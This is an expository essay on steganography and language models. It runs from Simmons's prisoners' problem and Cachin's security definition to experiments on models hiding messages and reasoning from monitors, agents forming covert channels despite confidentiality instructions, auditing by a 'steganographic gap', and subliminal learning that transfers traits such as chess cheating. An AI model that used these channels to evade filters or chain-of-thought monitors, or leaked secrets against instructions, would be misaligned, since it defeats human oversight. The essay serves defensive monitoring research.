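The treaty work was classified, so in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984) Simmons presented the idea to other cryptographers as a story about a prison. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the story a "ruse" to draw academics' attention to arms treaty verification.

Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them at any sign of a secret message. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters about something else. By convention, the warden knows their method, so their only advantage is a secret key they shared beforehand.

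In the treaty proposal, the sensor corresponds to Alice, Moscow to Bob, and the American monitoring station to the warden. A content filter on a language model also corresponds to the warden. Some wardens alter the letters as well as read them, but most of the theory concerns a warden who only reads them.

### Cachin's definition

Cryptographers had known since 1949 that a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, keeps the message's contents perfectly secret. In 1998, Anderson and Petitcolas complained that there was still no comparable theory for hiding a message's existence. Cachin proposed one that year and published a fuller version in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000).

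He treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Ordinary letters follow one probability distribution, P, and letters with hidden messages follow another, Q. The warden sees a letter and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two,

D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum covers every possible letter x. D is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

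Say that Alice ends half of her ordinary letters with "love" and half with "yours". If she ends 60 per cent of her secret letters with "love", and they are otherwise like the ordinary ones, then

D = 0.5 log₂ (0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

If she keeps to half and half, D is zero, so the letter gives the warden no evidence either way. No test can then do better than guessing without reading it.

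When D is above zero, it still limits how well the warden can do. Let α be the proportion of ordinary letters that the warden wrongly flags, and β the proportion of secret letters that the warden misses. Cachin shows that

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D.

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is 0. The first term vanishes and the second becomes log₂(1/β), so β is at least 2^(−D). If D is 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 2^(−0.1), or about 93 per cent, of the secret letters.

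Even this is optimistic for the warden, who can catch the other 7 per cent without risking a false alarm only if those letters contain something that never appears in an ordinary one. In the example with the two endings, any letter could be innocent, so a warden who refuses to risk a false alarm can never flag anything.

Accepting some false alarms doesn't help much. If D is 0.1 and the warden wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary letters, the warden can catch at most about 17 per cent of secret ones. If only one letter in 10,000 is secret, that means nearly 3,000 false alarms for every secret letter caught.

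The warden does better over a long correspondence. If Alice hides a message in every letter and the letters are independent, their relative entropies add up. At 0.1 bits per letter, 100 letters total 10 bits, and the lowest possible miss rate for a warden with no false alarms falls from 93 per cent for one letter to 2^(−10), or about 0.1 per cent, for all 100. Cachin shows that for long sequences, if the warden knows both distributions and tolerates a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's miss rate shrinks at roughly this pace. A small D therefore protects Alice if she hides messages only occasionally, but she needs a D of zero to keep hiding them indefinitely.

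Encrypting the hidden message isn't enough to make D small. In one of Cachin's examples, every ordinary text is a string of bits with an even number of 1s. Alice encrypts her message perfectly, but inserting it always makes the number of 1s odd, so the warden can detect every text that contains a hidden message by counting the 1s.

Cachin also warned that the definition depends on how accurately P describes real letters. In 1998 nobody could write down the probability of an actual letter. If ordinary letters were random bits, Alice could send encrypted text openly and D would be zero, but Cachin noted that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

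### What language models add

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. A computer can therefore calculate P for text that a model writes.

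An outside program can take over picking the tokens. It uses a secret key shared with a receiver to make choices that depend on the hidden message but look random to everyone else. If it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, P and Q are the same and D is zero. The model needs no skill at deception, because the sender is whoever controls the program.

This works better for a chatbot than for a spy. A spy's letters have to resemble human writing, which a model's probabilities only approximate. A chatbot's ordinary output is the model's own text, so the probabilities describe it exactly, provided the outside program uses the chatbot's usual model and settings. Cachin's definition also allows for circumstances everyone knows about, such as the weather on the day of a letter, by comparing P and Q under the same circumstances. For a chatbot, the prompt is one of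 these circumstances.

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, are more sceptical of formal guarantees. They accept that language models have made the assumptions behind them more realistic, but point out that there is no limit on how wrong a model's predictions can be. This objection is good if the text carrying the hidden message has to pass as human writing, but weaker if readers already know that a model wrote it.

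They make no formal claim for their own method, which hides one meaningful text inside another with the same number of tokens. They hid three Reddit posts, each in 100 different cover texts of 85 tokens, and used a language model to calculate each cover text's probability. These probabilities fell within the range for 1,000 real posts, so this measure alone would not have exposed any single cover text. But on average the cover texts were less probable than the posts hidden in them, and this was also true when a second, smaller model was used. A warden who collects many such texts could therefore find evidence of hiding, even without the model that produced them.

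Norelli and Bronstein also describe how a company might use such a method. It could publicly offer a model that gives only acceptable answers and hide an unfiltered model's answers inside them. Customers with the key could read the hidden answers, but a filter on the public text would not block anything.

### How many bits fit in a reply

The amount a sender can hide depends on how unpredictable the ordinary text is. If a model gives the possible next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the choice is

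H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A choice among four equally likely words can carry 2 bits of a hidden message. But Norelli and Bronstein note that after "Gaius Julius" in a sentence about the Gallic wars, a good model gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 per cent, so the choice of that word can carry very little.

If D is zero, the hidden message cannot have more entropy than the whole text. The receiver recovers the message from the text and the key, so for any given key, different messages must produce different texts. The text must therefore be at least as unpredictable as the message, and when D is zero, it is exactly as unpredictable as ordinary text. Cachin proved that a sender can come close to this limit while keeping D per unit of text arbitrarily small, at least for long texts made up of independent pieces with the same distribution. Real sentences don't have this structure, so his proof does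 not directly cover them.

A measurement by Norelli and Bronstein gives a rough idea of the entropy of prose. In a magazine article of about 1,300 tokens, only around 40 per cent of the tokens were the ones that a model with 8 billion parameters ranked as most probable. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its top-ranked token has an average probability of about 0.4. The entropy of a probability distribution is never less than −log₂ of its highest probability, so the average entropy must be at least −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.3 bits per token.

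A chatbot's replies may be more predictable than a magazine article. Assuming an average of 1 bit per word, a 300-word reply has a ceiling of

300 × 1 = 300 bits.

That is enough for four 64-bit encryption keys or the addresses of 30 missile silos, but Gligor's satellite image of 2.1 million bits would need about 7,000 such replies. At 0.1 bits per word, which might be realistic for a reply made up mostly of standard phrases, the limit falls to 30 bits, still enough to identify three silos.

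The total is large because the sender has a choice at almost every word, and 300 bits correspond to 2³⁰⁰ equally likely replies.

Anderson and Petitcolas warn that such calculations give an upper limit on what a sender can hide, not a safe amount. A sender who doesn't know how well the warden understands ordinary text has to stay well below that limit, and perhaps send less and less as the warden sees more letters. But a sender with the model's exact probabilities can in principle approach the limit safely, because the warden has no better description of ordinary text.

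### Why a content filter cannot settle the matter

If the relative entropy D is zero, a content filter that blocks 2 per cent of ordinary replies will also block 2 per cent of replies with hidden messages, because its decision depends only on the text and any given text is as likely in one group as in the other. Using a larger model as the filter doesn't help, because in Cachin's analysis no processing of the text can increase D. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the sender and receiver share a key, that the sender reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and that the text arrives unaltered.

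Sharing a key is easy if one person both installs the outside program and reads the replies. It is harder for two parties who have never been in contact, although Anderson and Petitcolas showed that Alice may need only Bob's public key if the warden only reads the messages and doesn't alter them. The key also puts the sender at risk because it has to be stored somewhere. An investigator who searches the server might find the key or the program that uses it, whereas a filter checks only the text.

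The receiver usually also needs the same model and prompt as the sender, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot user knows what they asked but may not know the standing instructions that the operator adds to each question. This obstacle may not last, because some newer methods work without both sides having full access to the same model.

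Even if both sides have the same model, their computers can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same input, and the receiver may then decode the wrong message. The receiver's software may also divide the text into tokens differently from the sender's, for example by treating "notebook" as one token instead of two. Yan and colleagues call it an open problem to prevent these token errors completely without changing the distribution or using much computation. Mismatched probabilities and tokens make a message harder to recover without making it easier for a filter to detect.

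Errors in reproducing the distribution help the inspector. Yan and colleagues list six methods as provably secure but mark two of them, ADG and Meteor, both from 2021, as changing the model's distribution, so their D is above zero. These two may still be undetectable in practice, and an alternative definition of security from 2002 allows a difference if no inspector with realistic computing power could find it. "Provably secure" can therefore refer to guarantees of different strength. Even a method with a correct proof could fail in use if the software rounds the probabilities or leaves out rare words.

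Small flaws of this kind add up. If a method deviates by 0.001 bits per word, D for a 300-word reply is 0.3, and an inspector with no false alarms misses at least 81 per cent of such replies. For 100 independent replies from the same sender, D is 30 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to about one in a billion. To approach that rate, the inspector would have to know the flaw precisely and examine the replies together, but a content filter usually judges them one at a time.

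Yan and colleagues found that the five detectors researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, and that detectors based on large language models are still rare. If a method evades the older detectors, that is only weak evidence that it would evade a current one.

The easiest assumption for an operator to break is that the text arrives unaltered. In many methods, a single changed word can corrupt the rest of the hidden message, so rewording a reply before it is sent may destroy a message that no filter could detect.

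An operator could also remove the sender's freedom to choose, as in the remedy for signatures. If the random numbers used to pick the tokens come from a recorded starting value, each prompt has exactly one correct reply, and a second computer can regenerate it and compare it with the reply that was sent. The small differences between computers that cause problems for the receiver would also cause some false alarms in this check. The check is more powerful than a content filter because it uses the prompt, the model and the starting value as well as the text. But it offers no protection if the operator is hiding the messages, as in Norelli and Bronstein's example.

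## Tests of whether language models can hide messages in ordinary text

In the methods of the previous section, an outside program picks the words and the language model only supplies the probabilities. A model might also hide a second message in its reply itself. An investigator would then find no suspicious program on the server.

Discussions of this risk often conflate three possibilities. A model may be able to pass a hidden message to another model. It may be able to reason in hidden form, using innocent-looking text as notes to itself on a different problem. Or it may develop either ability without being asked to. By October 2026, there was good evidence that models can pass hidden messages, but much less that they can reason in hidden form. In at least one experiment, models had also begun passing hidden messages despite being told not to.

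### Passing a message to another model

The first tests date from 2023 and 2024. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reports that Motwani and colleagues found GPT-4 could transmit a secret in up to 26 per cent of attempts, and that Mathew and colleagues got models to hide messages of up to about 4.6 bits. Mathew and colleagues also showed that training a model against a monitor could produce hidden messages. The models in those experiments are now several generations old.

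In July 2025, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, whose method later researchers have copied. One instance of a model gets an everyday question and a private phrase of up to four words and 20 characters, and must hide the phrase in its answer to the question. A second instance tries to recover the phrase, while a monitor that knows neither the phrase nor the encoding rates how suspicious the answer looks. The models could not get short messages past the monitor under ordinary conditions, but they could succeed if they had a private scratchpad for planning and had agreed on an encoding with the second instance. The agreed encoding serves the same purpose as the secret key that Simmons's prisoners shared before their arrest.

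If the receiver fails to recover the phrase in such a test, the fault may lie in the encoding or the decoding. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each wrote 400 answers under each of six encoding instructions, 7,200 in all. Each model then tried to decode its own answers. A separate program, which knew the phrase, checked whether a fixed set of procedures could reconstruct it from the text.

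Gemini recovered 89 per cent of its own phrases, Claude 59 per cent and GPT 53 per cent. The checking program found the phrase in another 168 answers where the receiver had missed it. In 706 answers, the phrase appeared in a pattern that the instructions had not specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of these answers. An inspector who looks only for the encodings in the instructions would miss such patterns. The program could not account for 946 of the successful recoveries.

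Receivers also differed greatly on identical text. From 158 answers that shared one of the unspecified patterns, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude one. On a mixed set of 72 answers, Claude improved from 5 correct to 57 when given instructions for finding the hidden symbols. A model used as a content filter may therefore miss a message that it could read with such instructions.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well the models could leak something like an encryption key, because a receiver can use context to guess an English phrase but not a random key. The phrases come from a list of 412, so a receiver with the list would need at most about 8.7 bits (log₂ 412) to identify one. The receivers did not have the list, but they knew to expect a short English phrase. When Tailor and colleagues altered one character of the hidden message in 58 answers, Gemini returned the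 altered phrase only 4 times and the original 44 times. It had apparently filled in the likeliest phrase instead of reading every letter.

Recovering a message also doesn't show that it was concealed, because many of the answers contained the coded phrase as a visible string of characters. In a side analysis, a monitor compared two groups of Gemini's less obvious answers with innocent answers to the same questions. It rated the answer with the hidden phrase as more suspicious in 98 per cent of pairs for one group and 72 per cent for the other, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The monitor therefore did better than chance even on the better-hidden group, but a filter with only that accuracy would raise many false alarms.

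More capable models can hide messages accurately in text that looks ordinary. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, gave eight leading models a list of values to hide and an encoding to use. Several combinations of model and encoding conveyed nearly all the values in text that a monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated as ordinary. GPT-5.5 could do this from a description of the task, without examples.

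### Reasoning in hidden form

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of dangerous plans. If a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing out steps, and the steps contain nothing about it, that is some evidence that the model has not solved it. This argument fails if a model can use steps that appear to be about one subject to work on another.

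Schulz and colleagues use the term "steganographic reasoning" only for this case. They distinguish it from encoded reasoning, in which the notes are illegible but not disguised as ordinary text. A monitor that cannot read encoded notes can still flag them.

Karpov began with a task that requires almost no reasoning. A model had to work out a simple sequence of numbers from a start, an end and a step, and hide it in the answer to an everyday question. A model that cannot count in hidden form presumably cannot do anything harder that way. Karpov ran more than 10,000 trials on 28 models, with their private reasoning switched off where possible. Most models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92 per cent of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits in total, 78 per cent at eight digits and 29 per cent at 16. It hid the whole sequence correctly in 54 per cent of trials at four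 digits and in none at 16. GPT-5.2 refused the request and then partly carried it out in 6 of 644 trials.

A later version of the study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on real problems in arithmetic, equations and mazes. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model, so that the model could usually solve the problems with plain notes but seldom without them. No model succeeded at hidden reasoning in more than 11 per cent of attempts on any type of problem. The models did better when they wrote meaningless filler before answering. The monitor caught them where they solved the hidden problem at a respectable rate.

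A correct hidden answer does not by itself show that the hidden notes helped the model find it. A model performs a good deal of computation internally for each word it writes, so it may find the first few intermediate results that way and merely copy them into the text, which is again message passing. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared each model's score with its score when it had to answer without notes.

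One of their tasks resembles a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. Theory suggests that a model of fixed size can follow only a limited number of moves without writing down where the ball is. On this task, no leading model scored higher with hidden notes than with none, though GPT-5.5 did improve with encoded notes that were not disguised. In the hidden notes, the first few positions were typically correct and the rest were no better than chance, as one would expect if the models were copying down results they had already computed.

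Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small gain from hidden reasoning on a simpler task, tracking a value that switches between two states. Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain and concluded that it probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

Their negative result has an important exception, which came from a packing puzzle. The model tries several ways of filling a container with weighted items and reports the best. The choice of which packings to try is largely arbitrary, so the text has plenty of room to hide information. With this puzzle as cover, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden two-state value through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without notes. None of the other eight models managed it.

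Training had a similar effect. Schulz and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. It learned encoded reasoning almost at once and hidden messaging within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training to hide reasoning in ordinary answers, it still placed only 69 per cent of the values correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the packing puzzle as cover, it reached 100 per cent in about 20 steps.

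Fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct worked examples, did better. Some models learned to reason inside ordinary answers, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to send messages. Fine-tuning never worked for several combinations of model and task.

These experiments switch off the chain of thought and have the model hide its reasoning in its final answer, because models have limited control over what they write in their chains of thought. They test whether a model can learn to hide reasoning, but a model that learns this might still be unable to do it in the text that developers monitor.

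### Hiding that nobody asked for

A developer who penalises a model for what appears in its chain of thought may teach it to write the same thing differently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that could earn a high reward through an action their developer would not want, in training that also put pressure on how they described that action. The models developed encodings, which generalised to related concepts. Skaf and colleagues took this as a further reason to avoid such pressure. Developers have a commercial motive to apply it, since customers who can see a model's reasoning prefer it to read well.

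Whether these models were hiding anything depends on how hiding is defined. Schulz and colleagues object that the models only learned to avoid the flagged words and that their reasoning stayed legible. Karpov likewise classifies the result as a cipher, which an investigator could uncover by questioning the model. Both objections seem right, but a monitor that searches for particular words would still have failed.

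*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes training in which small models were rewarded for fooling a monitor. They usually omitted the critical steps from their reasoning, which fooled the monitor but made their answers worse. When the monitor was warned about omissions, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped trying to fool it, while a 3-billion-parameter model began using steganography and its accuracy then collapsed.

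A larger model may avoid that drawback. In a variant of the packing experiment, Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, not the hidden notes. The model with 35 billion parameters learned nothing, but one with 397 billion reached 100 per cent accuracy within 30 steps and put correct hidden notes in its text. The researchers had supplied the encoding, so the model did not have to invent one.

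Unlike the experiments described so far, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) involved neither training nor a request to hide something. In its main experiment, one agent works for a security company and another for its customer. Both can see a public report on an incident, but only the security agent knows which of four connections is malicious, and it is instructed to keep this confidential. It writes a summary of the report, and a monitor blocks any summary that seems to disclose the finding or goes beyond the report. The customer's agent then picks a connection to block, and both agents learn whether the choice was right. They play 60 rounds and remember the earlier ones.

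The agents start without a shared code and have no other way to agree on one. The table shows each sender's average result over ten games. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and a blocked summary counted as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol was the receiver and the monitor in every game.

| Sender | Receiver's final accuracy | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
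| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sol and Terra formed a channel in every game, and Opus 5 did so in three of ten. The monitor blocked nearly all of Sonnet 5's final summaries, so Sonnet 5's low score is due to failed delivery at least as much as to any other cause.

Accuracy fell to 26.2 per cent when a fresh copy of Sol, with no memory of the game, read the same summaries Sol had written. When the researchers replaced a summary with one the sender had written for a different finding, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 tests. The information was therefore in the wording, and only a reader that had taken part in the earlier rounds could use it.

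An accuracy of 98.8 per cent among four options amounts to about 1.9 bits per summary if the receiver's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong connections. Once established, such a channel could carry a 64-bit key in about 34 summaries, or 34 approved supply requests on the ship, if the sender could divide the key into two-bit pieces.

Two copies of a model may not need the practice rounds. In a separate test, Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of Sol to match four private values with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers that had never interacted favoured the same matching, from clear skies to thunderstorms. Copies of one model start with shared expectations, which can partly replace a shared key.

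The experiment was easy for the agents in some respects. There were only four possible secrets, the agents got feedback after every round, and their joint score depended on the receiver knowing what the sender had to withhold. The incentive therefore conflicted with the instruction. The set-up was artificial, although companies do reward agents for completing joint tasks while restricting what they may share. Rewording every summary from the first round onward slowed the agents' learning but did not prevent it in any of the three games where it was used.

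The monitor was also at a disadvantage because it was shown only one summary at a time. An auditor with a record of past summaries and the true findings could have looked for a connection between them. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers worked out the sender's code from its final messages and the true values. With that code, they could decode fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time.

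### Measuring a hidden message by its usefulness

Cachin's test needs a description of ordinary text. A model's own probabilities can provide one when an outside program is suspected of hiding messages, but not when the model itself is, because the probabilities would already reflect any messages the model hides. Collecting a sample of the model's reasoning without hidden messages would require already knowing which reasoning has none, which the test is meant to determine.

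Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, avoid the problem by measuring how useful a text is to its readers. They give the text to a receiver, who may know the code, and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. Both attempt a task whose correct answers the auditor knows, first without the text and then with it.

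Let R₀ and R₁ be the receiver's best achievable scores without and with the text, and S₀ and S₁ the sentinel's. The steganographic gap is the difference between what the two readers gain:

gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version,

normalised gap = 1 − (S₁ − S₀) / (R₁ − R₀).

If the receiver gains something and the normalised gap is between 0 and 1, the normalised gap is the fraction of the text's usefulness that the receiver can exploit but the sentinel cannot.

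Suppose the task is to predict whether the ship sails tonight, and without the supply request both readers are right half the time. The request raises the accomplice's accuracy to 90 per cent and the sentinel's to 54 per cent, gains of 40 and 4 percentage points. The gap is therefore 36 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. The sentinel's small gain might come from something innocent, such as the size of the order.

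The measure gave the expected results in tests. In one, Anwar and colleagues put a growing share of a model's reasoning into a simple cipher before showing it to the sentinel, while the receiver saw the original. When the same model served as both sentinel and receiver, the normalised gap rose from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully ciphered text.

Another test used models trained to use private codewords while following a series of coin flips. A model with a large set of codewords had a normalised gap of 0.92 against a sentinel that knew none of them, and 0.29 against one that knew some. A model with a smaller set had a gap of 0.70 against the sentinel that knew none. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. The gap also shrank when a sentinel had more time to think about the text, because it began to work out the codewords.

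The measure does not detect signals that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on biased records to summarise loan applications, and it learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively. An untrained model could predict the loan decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at about 88 per cent, so there was no positive gap. A bank would want to know about this bias but would need a different test to find it.

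The gap can in principle reveal a message even if Cachin's D is zero, because it depends on what the receiver does with the text and not on how the text looks. In the incident game, for example, a monitor approved every summary. With its memory of the game, Sol as receiver scored 98.8 per cent on the real summaries and 27.5 per cent on a standard reply that was the same for every finding, a gain of 71.3 points. If a copy without that memory serves as the sentinel, its score of 26.2 per cent is a gain of 1.2 points over guessing, and the normalised gap is about 0.98.

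That calculation is possible only because the researchers controlled both agents and knew the secret. An auditor must be able to intercept the text, give it to the receiver under test conditions and see the effect before the test ends. A company can do this with its own agents, but nobody can do it with an outside accomplice. The test would also miss a receiver that stores the information and acts on it months later.

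The auditor must also choose the right task. In one experiment, the gap between receiver and sentinel on the same ciphered reasoning was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a problem, because the cipher left the numbers readable. The gap was large when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. A receiver that suspects an audit could also do badly on purpose. A sentinel that is less able than the receiver could produce a gap even when nothing is hidden, and Anwar and colleagues suggest checking for this by using several sentinels of different ability.

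Their tests relied on ciphers and codewords, and an attentive reader would notice many of them. Unlike Schulz and colleagues, they do not distinguish encoded reasoning from steganographic reasoning. The evidence that the gap works on text that passes for ordinary is therefore weaker than it appears from the figures, although the incident game is encouraging.

### Whether to monitor for steganography now

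In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Those tests appear in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model. Anthropic trains one copy of a simpler model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have carried hidden content. Anwar and colleagues point out that either result is hard to interpret, because the simpler model might fail to learn the code, or rewording might remove useful steps that were never hidden.

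No comparable test has turned up in a developer's system card or a government institute's report for any model released since mid-2026. The published evidence on these models comes from outside researchers, mainly Dineen and colleagues.

In the first version of his study, Karpov concluded that monitoring for steganography was "not yet required" for agents, though he wanted the tests to continue. In the later version, he claims only that prompting does not bring out steganographic reasoning in current leading models.

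There are good reasons to wait before building a monitor for steganographic reasoning. Nobody has observed such reasoning in a model that the public uses, and models that attempt it usually get the hidden problem wrong. Because it is so rare, the monitor would produce mostly false alarms. The training experiments with small models suggest that models more often fool a monitor by leaving out steps, so a developer with limited time might do better to look for those gaps.

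The case for acting earlier is that a developer who waits for a clear failure may already have deployed the model that produces it. Karpov's evidence has limits, several of which he lists himself. He used only prompts, so he could not have found an ability that appears during training. Schulz and colleagues then found that training can produce it, and that a convenient cover task makes this easy. Claude Opus models have also improved at the counting task, with accuracy averaged over all sequence lengths rising from 43 per cent for Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5.

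Karpov's conclusion also rests on tests of a model hiding its own reasoning, but agents can leak secrets to one another without hiding their reasoning. His advice still looks reasonable for a single model whose chain of thought a developer reads, as long as its tasks do not leave it a great many arbitrary choices. It does not hold for agents that repeatedly work together across a confidentiality boundary, since Sol and Terra formed a channel in all twenty of their games.

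An operator of those agents could first keep complete records of what they exchange and what information each one had at the time, which is probably a better place to start than a stricter filter on single messages. The operator could then run trials with invented secrets and check whether the receiver's choices vary with those secrets. This takes little work compared with monitoring every message, and without the records nobody could examine an exchange afterwards.

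## Traits passed between models through filtered training data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They usually filter out whatever they don't want the student to imitate. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from filtered data that have no apparent connection to the trait.

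Subliminal learning has a name similar to Simmons's subliminal channel, but it does not require anyone to send a message. In these experiments, the teacher model does an unrelated task, and the student model changes when it trains on the teacher's output.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers by adding up to ten more, each with at most three digits. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student model starts as a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, and they train it on the remaining lists. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

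This format excludes any words about owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also showed the data to other language models and that none could identify the trait.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Another method, which needs fewer computing resources, trains a small add-on called a low-rank adapter that restricts how the weights can change. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the fully fine-tuned student.

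The usual control is a student trained on lists from the same model without the instruction, which shows whether training on numbers by itself changes the student's favourite animal. To find out what in the lists carries the trait, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in three versions of Pythia, a small open model, and 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. In earlier studies of chatbots, similar changes, such as shuffling the numbers, removed most of the effect. The carrier therefore seems to differ from model to model.

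### From favourite animals to cheating at chess

A fondness for owls is harmless, but models in the original study also passed on misaligned behaviour, as Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the original study, give the clearest figures in *Beyond Owls*.

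One experiment used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Researchers altered a teacher model internally so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it generate lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games and won 43.2 per cent, whereas the original model tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers altered at random, tried in at most 7.3 per cent, so neither training on lists of numbers nor altering a teacher is enough by itself to explain the cheating.

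The chess students saw more than the lists, because they were also given the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position. A developer who trains a student on only the finished text gives it much less information. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to imitate an arbitrary mathematical function. Students that saw its probabilities on unrelated text partly learned the function too, but those that saw only the text learned the format of the answers and nothing useful about their values.

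Training on text alone strengthened an ability the model already had. When students trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, their scores on counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a conditional trait, using a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. Tests that didn't include women's names would have missed the trait.

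### Why a shared start pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small step T, and the student then takes one small training step S that brings its output on some input closer to the teacher's. Then S cannot point away from T, whatever the input is.

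To see why, let J record how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JT. If the student reduces the squared error with a step of size η, its weights change by S = ηJᵀJT. Multiplying the matching entries of S and T and adding the results gives

S · T = η |JT|² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the step either moves the student in the teacher's direction or does nothing if the teacher's change did not affect this output.

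Suppose a model has two weights, and training raised the teacher's by 3 and 1. If the output on a number task rises by 1 for each unit of either weight, the teacher's output is 4 higher than the student's. A step with η = 0.1 raises both of the student's weights by 0.4, so S · T = 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If the first weight also affects how the model answers questions about animals, the step shifts those answers too, although the student was trained only on numbers.

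*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step, so later steps may not stay aligned. Even if the student moves towards the teacher overall, it may not acquire a particular trait. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions.

Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, copying three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It then recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed in that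 direction, the student copied the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for a teacher that differs only in its instructions. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training on the numbers the teacher then generates teaches the student a similar shift. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the shift directly to the model never produced the preference, and those four preferences did not pass to students either.

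Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they created the teacher's preference by adding such a shift. When they gave the teacher an ordinary instruction instead, its students acquired the preference without showing the corresponding shift. The two teams mostly used different models, and the mechanism remains unsettled.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* had earlier proposed that particular numbers are tied to particular animals. Telling one model that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1 to 90 per cent. But Blank and colleagues report that later work still found transfer after excluding such numbers from training.

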